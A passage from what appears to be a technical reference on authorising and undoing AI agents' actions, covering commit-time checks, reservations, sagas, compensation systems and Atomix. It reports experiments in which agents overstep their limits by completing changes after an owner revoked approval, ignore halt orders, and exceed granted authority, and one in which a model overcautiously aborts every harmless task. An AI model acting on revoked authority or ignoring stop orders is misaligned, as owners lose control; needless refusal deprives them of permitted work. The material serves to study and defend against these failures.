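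Separate checks can all pass even if each kind of evidence comes from a different justification, whereas commit-time authorisation requires a single justification to supply every kind. If the owner reinstated approval 4, the service would still refuse the mixture but would accept approval 4 with its own evidence.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that every justification the rule accepts carries a live grant that its owner gave at the current version. He assumed that the services issuing evidence are honest, that no two justifications share an identifier, and that the policy requires a premise. If a service reused an identifier, a mixed approval could pass. When he removed the coherence check from his LangChain adapter, the mixed approval went through. He constructed this case himself and found no example of mixed approvals in a real product.

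Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, also test each request against a single grant, but they add another way for the grant to lapse. An agent may gain a new tool, or move from testing code to deploying it, while the grant stays the same. Their design suspends the grant if its owner did not allow for that kind of change. Under commit-time authorisation, someone would have to write that condition into the policy.

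### CommitGate and the single-use reservation

*CommitGate* is a program that applies the rule just before the enforcing service. A trusted adapter collects signed evidence directly from its owners. The agent can pass along justification identifiers but cannot supply or alter the evidence. CommitGate checks that each justification is complete, verifies the signatures, looks up the current state and compares the request with the binding. It then selects the first valid justification.

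That selection is provisional, so the enforcing service has to check authority again in the same locked operation as the change. In tests on three systems, each with one owner for all the relevant state, the selection and recheck together refused all 12 unauthorised changes and allowed all 12 authorised ones. A simple recheck of the resource let through 9 of the 12 unauthorised changes. An enforcing service that did all the checking itself was just as safe as CommitGate. CommitGate mainly adds a way to select among several justifications and a report of any missing evidence.

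If another service holds the approval, a lock on the ticket or the program won't stop the owner from revoking the approval in the middle of the change. CommitGate then uses a *reservation*, which here is a temporary hold on permission to make one exact change:

1. CommitGate selects a complete justification and asks the approval service for a reservation.
2. The approval service checks the justification again. If it is still valid, the service issues a reservation that names the approval, the exact effect, the versions of the policy and the resource, an expiry time and an identifier that it has never used before.
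3. The enforcing service compares the reservation with the request and the resource. In one transaction, it makes the change and records the identifier as used.

An agent can't use the reservation twice or for a different change. The approval service has given up control for a short time, as a participant in two-phase commit does when it votes yes, but the reservation, unlike the vote, expires on its own.

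The drawback is that the owner cannot take the reservation back. How long this lasts depends on the reservation's lifetime, τ, and on how far each service's clock may be from the true time, ε. Suppose the approval service issues the reservation at true time *t*:

- If its clock is fast by ε, it reads *t* + ε, and the service writes the expiry time as *t* + ε + τ.
- If the enforcing service's clock is slow by ε, it shows that expiry time only when the true time is *t* + τ + 2ε.

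The enforcing service can therefore accept the reservation for up to τ + 2ε after it is issued. If the owner revokes the approval immediately after that, the reservation remains valid for almost the whole period. With a lifetime of one second and clocks within 5 milliseconds of the true time, the deployment could go ahead up to 1.01 seconds after the owner revoked the approval.

Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with simulated clock ticks. He issued a reservation at tick 10 with an expiry at tick 12, and revoked the approval at tick 11. The enforcing service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. The approval service checks dependencies and eligibility when it issues the reservation, so cancelling the agent's branch of work a moment later doesn't cancel the reservation either.

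If an owner needs revocation to take effect immediately, the reservation must be cancellable or both services must coordinate the commit. Zheng and Yang's *CONTINUITY* (2026) instead checks for revocation again when the effect becomes final. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, *CONTINUITY* refused a permit because the owner had revoked its source during the permit's lifetime. A reservation would have allowed that permit. *CONTINUITY* also let a permit for version 7 of a ticket change version 8, which commit-time authorisation forbids. An owner who expects to change their mind would probably prefer *CONTINUITY*, but would probably prefer the reservation if the main concern is other people changing the ticket.

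### Seventeen faults in real products

To see whether these failures happen outside the laboratory, Santos-Grueiro collected security advisories from the makers of three agent products about faults they had fixed. An advisory counted if it named a repaired version, an approval or similar rule, and a lasting effect that the approval or rule did not cover. Seventeen qualified, and he left out four others because their wording was open to dispute.

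In 12 of the 17, the product did something other than what the person had approved, though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. One product, for example, displayed a command without some of its arguments, and another let an approval for a file transfer on one machine serve for a transfer on a different machine. A better-timed check would not have helped, because the approvals never covered what the product did, so the binding between approval and action has to catch these cases.

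In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of an approved script. The closest to a withdrawn approval is a fault in OpenClaw, one of the three products. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026), OpenClaw queued actions and did not check them against the current policy when it delivered them. An action could therefore still run after an owner had tightened the rules to forbid it.

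Software without AI has had the same problem. In November 2024, Jenkins (2024), a project whose software builds and releases programs, announced that one of its plug-ins let people rerun a build after approval of its script had been withdrawn. The notice on Openwall (2024) explains that the fault did not affect scripts that had never been approved. Santos-Grueiro ran the old and repaired versions of the plug-in and confirmed that the old one allowed a rebuild after the withdrawal and the repaired one blocked it.

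Each fix in the advisories added a check on only the script, the folder or the machine, whichever had caused the trouble. The advisories don't show how common these faults are, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and products whose makers publish few advisories would hardly appear.

### What models do when their authority changes

Products could rely less on such checks if models stopped when their authority ended. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. The agent received no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the status at any time.

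Each model had 36 runs with a change under each arrangement. The table shows how often it completed the task through an unauthorised effect when no service stood in its way:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
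| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused to answer some runs, which makes its remaining runs a selected group.

A notice works very well for the three stronger models. The status tool works only if the model uses it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with notices, it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

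In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner had withdrawn the approval or closed the agent's route, and none of the agent's tools could reveal this, so the "no signal" column should not be read as disobedience. In the other 14, reading the record again would have revealed the change, so the models deserve more of the blame. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of these 14 runs without authority, and Sonnet completed 9.

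An agent can also fail by stopping too readily. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro gave the models a record of each task and asked them to commit or abort, with no chance to check anything further. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 tasks whose records included an explicit warning that the authority was no longer valid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of these, but it also aborted all 54 tasks that had nothing wrong with them.

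Models may understand an order to stop and still carry on. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a halt order partway through a routine server check. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 runs. They mentioned the order every time it appeared as a message in the conversation but still finished the task, and they never mentioned it when it appeared in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in a command's output.

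These results look much worse than Santos-Grueiro's. This may be partly because his three stronger models are newer, and partly because his instructions told them in advance that a change in authority mattered, whereas Munirathinam's halts came unannounced. Munirathinam also tested a program that ended the agent's loop as soon as a halt appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the decision was left to the models.

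Asking the principal first seems to help too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 286 tasks with clear limits and pressures to exceed them, including an expired instruction that still seemed to apply. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the principal before finishing and 21.6% when it did not, but agents that ask may be more careful in general. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked a question, it had already overstepped before it asked.

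Overall, the evidence supports notifying the model promptly whenever its authority changes, in a place where it will treat the notice as an instruction. The evidence doesn't support relying on that notice, because an owner can revoke an approval after the model last checks it, and improving the model can't fix that.

### A refused release and a second route

Refusing the change protects the owner, but the agent still has a task to finish. Santos-Grueiro used OpenHands, a system for coding agents, to follow agents through whole releases. Each agent had to fix one of two historical bugs in a software library, test the fix and publish it. The release service could publish to *production*, which users rely on, or to *staging*, which is for trying out a release, and each destination had its own approval. Agents had instructions to publish to staging if they lost the approval for production.

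Each model did both tasks twice under four conditions. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet together were:

| Condition | Outcome of 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Approval stands, service checks it | 12 published to production |
| Owner revokes silently, service checks the approval | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Owner revokes visibly, service checks the approval | 12 published to staging |
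| Owner revokes silently, service checks only the resource | 12 published to production without authority |

All the code from these models passed its tests, including the code in the 12 unauthorised releases, so a company that judged its agents only by whether their code worked would not have noticed the problem.

After a silent revocation, none of these agents checked the status before first trying to publish. They learned of the revocation from the refusal, and nearly all then took the permitted route. This is encouraging, but the instructions had named that route in advance, so the test is little evidence of whether an agent would find one by itself. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they failed earlier in the task, so their runs provide very little evidence about recovery.

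The service study was a harder test of recovery. Each model had 108 runs that involved a protected service and included a change. In 42, the agent could still finish properly, for example by correcting the request or waiting for a required step. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In the other 66, the approval or the route was permanently unavailable, and the right response was to stop.

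### How long a reservation should last

CommitGate's extra checking takes little time. It added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with a simpler authoriser that used the same evidence, and less than 1 millisecond on average to a complete request, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

The reservation's lifetime matters more. Santos-Grueiro sent bursts of 16 simultaneous requests to services on cloud machines. In some tests each request had its own target, and in others all 16 wanted to change the same one:

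| Lifetime | Completed, separate targets, one machine | Completed, separate targets, two machines | Completed, same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 95.50% | 96.75% | 6.25% |
| 300 milliseconds | 99.95% | 100% | Not measured |
| 1 second | 100% | 100% | 6.25% |

When the requests had separate targets, they failed only because reservations expired, and a slightly longer lifetime fixed that. When they shared a target, exactly one request in 16 succeeded however long the reservations lasted, because the first change gave the target a new version and the other 15 reservations were still for the old one.

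The agent's own software can also use up a reservation's lifetime. On a desktop computer with all 16 workers in one program, the median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost nothing finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. In the cloud tests, giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds.

A longer reservation lifetime extends the period in which the owner cannot effectively revoke the approval. In the cloud tests, raising the lifetime from 300 milliseconds to 1 second more than tripled that period, for a gain of at most 0.05 percentage points. It would be better to measure the usual delay, set the lifetime slightly above it, and speed up the agent's software if that lifetime is too long.

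### What the check leaves out

Commit-time authorisation can block only effects that pass through the enforcing service. If an administrator's script can install a program directly, or the agent holds a password that bypasses the check, the owner's revocation will not prevent the installation. A refusal also cannot recover information that the agent has already disclosed.

The policy must also name every relevant fact. If it doesn't mention that deployments are forbidden during a holiday freeze, the service will approve one. Shu's design was perfect on the changes it covered, but it let through invalid effects in 25% of attacks on *CONTINUITY*'s test suite, because the suite included rules that the design didn't represent. On the same suite, Shu also tested a reconstruction of a design called CommitGuard, which let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro, whose paper Shu cites, replies that the reconstruction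 used a different policy and enforcing service from his own, so the figure doesn't measure CommitGate.

Naming too many facts causes the opposite problem, needless refusals. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter for the whole service, the protected services refused all nine harmless changes in one test because something unrelated had moved the counter. With approvals tied to the facts that mattered, all nine went through. Needless refusals can also reduce the owner's control. They lead to repeated requests for approval, which Surapani and colleagues warn tire people out and encourage them to grant a broad "remember my approval".

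In the experiments with separate approval and ticket services, Santos-Grueiro tested only revocations that came before the approval service issued the reservation. He tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only with simulated ticks, and he did not test long outages or recovery after a crash. He also combined CommitGate with Atomix, a system that controls when an agent's effects go out, but only in 20 scripted runs.

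### Who is left with the unfinished task

Santos-Grueiro explicitly excludes completion and recovery from his guarantee. For counterparties, this is the most important omission, because refusing one step does nothing about the steps already taken.

In one of his LangChain tests, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, each with an approval for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected service refused the second. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma and Fable obtained a fresh approval and finished. Sonnet read the ticket and stopped, and Qwen tried again without success. In those two cases the task was left half done, with only the first change applied, although every decision by the service was correct.

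Outsiders may have relied on the steps an agent took before a deployment. Suppose the agent told a partner firm that the new version would arrive at 15:00, and the firm stopped taking orders so it could prepare. At 14:59 the owner revokes the approval, and the service refuses the deployment. This protects the owner from an unwanted release, but the partner loses sales until someone tells it that the update isn't coming. The agent may not be able to send that message, because the owner approved only the deployment. Unless a separate grant covers the message, the partner has to wait for a person to notice.

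## A half-booked trip: sagas and compensating actions

At 15:00:02 the car-hire firm replies that it has no cars. Without one, the traveller can't get from the airport to the meeting, so the $420 flight and the $310 hotel room are useless. No coordinator can abort these bookings, because the airline and the hotel each committed theirs without waiting for the rest of the trip. Someone has to cancel them, and the standard method for doing so in an orderly way is almost forty years old.

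### Steps that commit one at a time

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to help databases run tasks that last for hours, during which a single transaction would keep its data locked. They split the task into smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which commits by itself and releases its locks at once. For each step *T*ᵢ, a programmer also writes a compensating action *C*ᵢ. The whole is a *saga*, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

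- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, if every step succeeds.
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁, if the saga gives up after step *j*.

In the trip, *T*₁ is the flight, *T*₂ the hotel and *T*₃ the car. The car booking fails, so *j* is 2 and the full sequence is book flight, book hotel, cancel hotel, cancel flight. Unlike an atomic two-phase commit, a saga lets outsiders see and use its half-finished results.

The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could raise the price of the room before the agent cancels it. The recovery system in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a stricter rule. It may not undo a step while anything that depends on that step exists or could still take effect.

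### Going back and going forward

Undoing the completed steps is *backward recovery*. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe *forward recovery*, in which the system restarts from a *save-point*, a stored record of the saga's progress, and continues to the end. If the system stores a save-point before every step, it can recover from a crash without compensating for any completed steps, as long as the interrupted step can eventually succeed.

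Backward and forward recovery can be combined. With a save-point just after the flight, the agent could cancel only the hotel and then book a different one that runs a shuttle to the meeting. The traveller would keep the flight and no longer need a car. A database saga would normally rerun the same program from the save-point, whereas an agent can look for a different plan. This makes forward recovery more useful to agents, but it also makes an agent's compensating actions harder to write in advance.

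An agent may also crash after a firm accepts a booking but before the agent records that there is anything to undo. Temporal's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for users of a system that runs long tasks, recommends registering each compensating action before starting the step it would undo. Its example opens a customer account in four steps. The last step, adding a bank account, fails. The system then disconnects the bank account, removes the client and clears the address, although the bank account may never have been added. Compensating actions must therefore be harmless when there is nothing to undo, and safe to repeat.

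Even a harmless cancellation can fail if it arrives before the booking is made. Suppose the agent cancels the car at 15:00:01, while its booking request is still waiting at the firm. The firm finds no booking to cancel, then accepts the request a second later, leaving the car booked. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same problem when an agent asks whether a booking exists, since "no" may only mean "not yet". The agent can rely on a "no" only if the firm has promised a time by which any accepted request will have taken effect.

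### What a cancellation leaves behind

A compensating action should undo only the agent's own change, because restoring the old data would also erase changes others have made since. Garcia-Molina and Salem use the example of an airline seat. Suppose a flight has 20 free seats, the agent books one, and three other passengers then book one each, leaving 16. Cancelling the agent's seat should bring the count to 17, but restoring the earlier figure of 20 would let the airline sell three occupied seats again.

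Cancelling may not recover all the money either. An early version of the trip-booking design in *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has the agent cancel a flight "with applicable fees" and a hotel according to the hotel's policy. If the airline keeps $150 and the hotel refunds everything, the traveller loses $150 and has no trip.

Other people may also have acted on the booking while it existed. The hotel may have turned away another guest, and a colleague may have seen the flight in the traveller's calendar and bought a seat on it. A saga doesn't trace or warn the people affected, so after it undoes the booking, the colleague still has a seat on a flight the traveller won't be taking.

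### The step that cannot be undone

Some steps, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, have no useful compensating action. Suppose the flight is non-refundable, the hotel and car are free to cancel, and one trip in ten fails because no car is available. An agent that buys the flight first loses $420 on each failed trip, or an average of $42 per attempted trip. Buying the flight last avoids this loss, because the agent learns that there is no car before it pays for the ticket.

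The safest order is therefore to begin with the steps that can be undone, then take the one that can't, and leave for last only steps that the agent can repeat until they succeed. If something fails before the irreversible step, the agent can undo the earlier steps and cancel cleanly. If something fails afterwards, it retries until the transaction is complete. With two irreversible steps, no order removes the risk, because the second may fail after the first has succeeded. The confirmation e-mail belongs at the end, and a system can hold it back until everything else is settled.

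This order also helps if the agent's authority ends before it buys the flight, because everything it has booked so far is still free to cancel, as long as someone has permission to cancel it.

An agent sometimes has good reason to buy the flight first. Chang and Geng put flights before hotels because the hotel dates depend on which flights are available. An agent can often look up a flight first and buy it last, but the price may rise or the last seat may sell in the meantime. When seats are scarce and hotel rooms are plentiful, the risk of being unable to get home may outweigh the risk of a wasted ticket.

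### SagaLLM: a model writes the undo

In a traditional saga, programmers know every step in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the system has to find the right way to cancel whatever the agent did. *SagaLLM* gives most of this work to language models. Once a person has approved an itinerary, a model turns it into a workflow. The model also creates one agent to carry out each booking and a second to compensate for it. A separate validation agent checks the results before they count as committed.

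The system logs each booking's inputs, outputs and reasons, and the information needed to undo it. It also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which. After a failure, a coordinator uses the graph to find the smallest set of affected bookings, undoes them in reverse order and replans that part of the trip. The example is a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train.

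Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling puzzles from REALM-Bench, a set of planning problems, rather than on this trip. The puzzles were a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner, each with and without a disruption. They compared SagaLLM with four models available in March 2025. In the disrupted wedding, an accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times around the airport. Claude 3.7 identified the accident but didn't increase the driving time, and DeepSeek R1's plan sent a driver to an airport he had already reached. Chang and Geng credit only SagaLLM with handling the accident correctly, although they also call GPT-o1's plan feasible.

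SagaLLM handles the delay by leaving the completed part of a journey unchanged and adjusting the rest. If a driver is 10 minutes into a 40-minute journey, the remaining 30 minutes become 90, for a total of 100. This is a sensible use of a record of past actions, but "compensation" here means correcting a timetable. The puzzles involved no refunds or fees, and no hotel that could refuse a cancellation. The paper also describes individual plans without reporting success rates, so its results are weak evidence about undoing real bookings.

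### Robust Agent Compensation: a program runs the undo

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take most of the recovery away from the model. RAC sits between an agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, RAC goes through three stages:

1. It tries again if the fault looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
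3. If neither works, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for every completed call, undoing dependent steps first.

RAC then reports the outcome to the agent, so the agent can decide what to do next without having to resolve the failure itself.

To find the right compensating action, RAC checks the pairs of actions the agent's developer has supplied and the tool's own description, where the tool's maker can name "cancel flight" as the counterpart of "book flight". If neither provides a match, RAC queries a language model. It also has to find the inputs for the compensating action, such as the confirmation number the airline returned. In most of the tests, the researchers let the model find the pairs.

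They compared RAC with SagaLLM, with a plain agent built on the LangGraph framework, and with the same agent instructed to recover from failures. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash. SagaLLM's published code failed when they ran it, so they tested a version they had repaired, which may not perform as its designers intended.

On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task or gives up without leaving side effects. In the airline tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of runs and the plain agent in 82%. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs and RAC in 99%, but SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. Nearly all of SagaLLM's telecom successes were therefore runs in which it gave up without leaving side effects.

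The more relevant tests were three new problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The researchers ran each one three times:

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

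The last problem is the closest to the half-booked trip, because the agent has to cancel the first two flights. RAC did best, but it recorded 15 compensations. Even if that figure covers all three runs, they needed only six in total. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four methods failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the methods confidently, but they suggest that a better model alone won't solve the problem.

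SagaLLM's failures show what can happen when a model keeps revising its plan. In an extra run without limits, on the problem with permanent breakdowns, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping without a solution. If these had been hotel bookings, hotels would have taken rooms off sale and put them back thousands of times, and the trip would still not have happened.

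Zhu and colleagues found further evidence for not leaving recovery to the model. In simulated tasks with missing replies and partly finished work, two models reached a confirmed safe completion in 30 of 58 cases when a planning program recommended each next action, and in 9 of 58 without the recommendations. The program doesn't seem to need to be very sophisticated. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler controllers each completed 28 of 37 tasks.

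### "No known undo" and "nothing to undo"

RAC treats a tool with no known compensating action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless tools, such as a command that prints text on a screen, have no opposite, and an error every time an agent used one would make RAC unbearable to use. They call this assumption a simplification and leave better solutions to future work.

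RAC's approach fails for the steps that matter most. Neither an e-mail nor text printed on a screen has an undo action, so RAC would treat a confirmation e-mailed to the traveller's client like printed text. After the rollback, the agent could count everything as undone while the client still expected a visitor. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings suggest that tools like e-mail, whose effects can't be undone, are common.

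*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a safer approach, which sorts actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. Somebody has to do the sorting, but mistakes are then easier to find. The system can also ask for permission before using a tool that nobody has classified.

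### Permission to undo

All of this assumes that the agent is still allowed to cancel what it booked. In the half-booked trip it isn't, because its grant ended at 15:00:00. If RAC tried to cancel the hotel at 15:00:05, the hotel's system could refuse the expired credential. When a compensation fails, RAC's published algorithm reports an error to the user and stops, so it wouldn't try to cancel the flight. Temporal instead recommends logging the failure and continuing with the other compensations. The agent would then at least try to cancel the flight, and the airline might accept.

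Little research addresses this problem directly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, examined 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. None of the works it classified measured how well a system undoes the effects of an agent's tools after the agent's authority has lapsed.

Two designs differ on whether permission to act includes permission to undo the action. Under the *Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, a rule that permits an action under some condition also implicitly permits its compensation if the condition later stops holding. For the trip, permission to book until 15:00 would include permission to cancel afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

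The implicit rule is convenient, and it probably matches what most people would want if they thought about it. But cancelling can do more harm than booking, for example if it gives up the last seat home. If the traveller revoked the grant because someone had hijacked the agent, an implied right to cancel would let the hijacker go on cancelling bookings. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about permissions in general, that being allowed to read a document does not mean being allowed to send it to someone. It is therefore better to settle the right to undo explicitly before the first booking, and there are four main ways to do so.

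The traveller could issue a separate undo-only grant that lasts longer. It might let the agent cancel only the bookings it made, once each, for at most $200 in fees, until 15:10. The nearest tested example is in *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026), where an agent that loses permission to issue refunds keeps a separate permission to look up whether an earlier refund went through. Marla and Bhatnagar ran 336 test histories of one artificial refund on two systems. The policy that looked up the refund and never resent it passed all 42 of its histories on each system, while three policies that resent it passed between 30 and 36. In 6 of the 42, the outcome stayed unknown and the system kept the refund's allowance reserved.

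This supports letting an agent look up which bookings exist after its main grant ends, as it must for the car anyway. It is weaker support for letting the agent cancel them, because a mistaken cancellation, unlike a mistaken look-up, can lose a seat. The evidence is also limited because the same people wrote the policies and the checker. An undo-only grant seems safe enough after an ordinary expiry, but after a revocation the traveller should be able to end that grant as well.

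A *coordinator with its own authority* could undo the bookings instead. Temporal warns that if someone cancels a task, any compensation started from within the cancelled part fails at once, so it tells programmers to run compensations in a separate part that the cancellation can't reach. This keeps the undo program running, but the hotel still has to accept its credential, so the coordinator needs a permission that doesn't end with the agent's. Temporal also advises letting compensations retry until they succeed, with no overall time limit, which implies a permission with no fixed end. A coordinator that can cancel bookings for thousands of travellers at any time is an attractive target for attackers, and a single fault could ruin many trips.

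Alternatively, the agent could ask for holds that expire unless confirmed, such as a room kept until 18:00. Nobody then needs authority to cancel them. This is the safest choice for a traveller whose agent may disappear, but many firms will offer only short holds or none, and the agent must confirm every hold before its authority ends.

Finally, the system could *return the decision to the principal*. The traveller has the authority to cancel, and may prefer to keep the flight. But Zhu and colleagues note that an operator may not respond before the deadline. A useful hand-over would list each booking with its reference number, fee and last time for free cancellation. If no reply had come about the car booking, it would say that the car's status was unknown. Without that list, the traveller would have to work out what the agent had done before undoing any of it.

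The table shows what happens to the hotel room in each case, supposing that the traveller doesn't read messages until 21:00.

| Answer | Who releases the room | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo-only grant | The agent | 15:00:05 | A faulty or hijacked agent cancels bookings the traveller wants |
| Coordinator | The coordinator | 15:00:05 | One program holds lasting power over many people's bookings |
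| Expiring hold | The hotel | 18:00 | The hold ends before the trip is complete, or the hotel loses a sale |
| Return to the principal | The traveller | 21:00 | Nobody acts in time |

For an ordinary trip, the best arrangement is probably a hold where the firm offers one, a narrow permission that only lets the agent undo bookings where it doesn't, and a message to the traveller in either case. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

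### The latest safe start

Often the agent will have only one grant, which covers both booking and cancelling. It then has to stop making new bookings while it still has time to undo the old ones. The following rule for when to stop is this reference's own calculation:

latest safe start = *E* − *d* − *U* − *m*

Here *E* is the time the grant ends, *d* is the longest the new step could take, *U* is the time needed to undo everything so far plus the new step, and *m* is a margin for differences between clocks. *U* includes the new step because the agent may have to cancel it without knowing whether it succeeded.

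Suppose that a booking takes up to 20 seconds, that undoing all three bookings takes 90 seconds, and that the clock margin is 5 seconds. The agent must send the car request at least 115 seconds before 15:00:00, which is 14:58:05. If each cancellation takes 30 seconds and the agent makes them one at a time, the rule gives these limits for the whole trip:

| Step | *d* | *U* | *m* | Latest safe start | When the agent started |
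|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 20 s | 30 s | 5 s | 14:59:05 | 14:57:00 |
| Hotel | 20 s | 60 s | 5 s | 14:58:35 | 14:59:00, 25 seconds late |
| Car | 20 s | 90 s | 5 s | 14:58:05 | 14:59:58, 113 seconds late |

Each extra booking moves the limit earlier because there is more to undo, so the agent should check that it has time for the whole plan before it makes the first booking. Three bookings of 20 seconds each, 90 seconds of undoing and the margin come to 155 seconds, so the agent could safely have started booking as late as 14:57:25. It started in time but then let two minutes pass before booking the hotel.

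The rule is somewhat too strict for some firms. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check when the effect takes place. If the airline checks only on acceptance, the last cancellation request has to reach it and pass the check before 15:00:00, but the airline can complete the cancellation afterwards.

The rule is too lenient if a cancellation takes longer than expected. A 90-second estimate is wrong if the website is down for an hour, and a cancellation that the agent may have to retry indefinitely has no maximum duration. The rule also does not protect against revocation, because a traveller who revokes the grant at 14:57:30 leaves the agent no time to undo anything. That case needs one of the four arrangements above.

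Reserving the last 115 seconds also uses up almost a fifth of a ten-minute grant. With a two-minute grant, it would leave the agent five seconds to arrange everything else and start the car booking. AP2's advice to make grants as short as possible therefore works better if the right to cancel lasts longer than the right to buy.

### The price of a refused cancellation

Even with a prompt cancellation, the hotel has kept the room off sale for 65 seconds and processed a booking and a refund. If its system rejects the cancellation because the agent's grant has expired, and the traveller doesn't cancel until 21:00, the room will have been off sale for six hours. Few people look for a hotel room that late, so it may well stay empty.

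Who loses money depends on the hotel's terms. If the traveller paid in advance and free cancellation ended at 18:00, the traveller loses $310. If the hotel takes payment on arrival and has no card number, it loses the night's income. In both cases, refusing the agent blocked an action the traveller would almost certainly have wanted.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes shared systems for reversing agents' unintended actions, suggests that those who have to do the reversing may resist. They would have to check and approve requests, and mistakes in overseeing an agent would burden them. A hotel that receives many abandoned bookings from agents can protect itself by asking for a deposit, but travellers whose agents always finish on time will then have to pay it too.

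## Atomix: holding back steps that cannot be undone

An agent can cancel a hotel room, which the hotel can then resell, but it cannot undo an e-mail that the recipient has already read. Suppose the agent in the half-booked trip had e-mailed the traveller's client before the car-hire firm replied, promising a visit at 10:00 the next morning. The client might have turned down another appointment, and a second e-mail withdrawing the promise would not bring that appointment back. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe a similar case, in which a supplier acts on an offer that an agent later withdraws. They conclude that the only protection is to control when outsiders can see the offer.

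*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents through a runtime, which is software that sits between an agent and its tools. Common agent frameworks treat a tool's effect as final as soon as the tool returns. Atomix separates the tool's return from its final effect, so if an agent asks to send an e-mail at 14:58, the mail server may receive it minutes later or never.

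### Three classes of effect

Each tool needs an *adapter*, a short piece of code that tells Atomix which records a call reads or changes, how to recognise a repeat of the call, and which class its effect belongs to. The class determines what Atomix does:

| Class | Examples | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel booking, database change | Runs the tool at once | Accepts the effect as final | Runs the compensating action |
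| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Stores the change and tells the agent that it is staged | Makes the change | Discards the change |
| Irreversible | E-mail, bank transfer | Holds the call and tells the agent that it is queued | Runs the tool | Discards the call |

Atomix uses "reversible" loosely enough to include bookings with a cancellation fee, though it does record the fee as something left over after an abort. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, nothing an agent arranges with a hotel would count as reversible.

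### Sealing and the progress rule

A developer decides which steps belong to one transaction. For the trip, these could be the three bookings and the confirmation e-mail. The *orchestrator*, the program that runs the agent's steps, *seals* the transaction once every call in it has returned or stopped. From then on, Atomix treats any new read or effect as a violation and aborts. Without the seal, Atomix might send the e-mail before the agent attempts another booking that fails.

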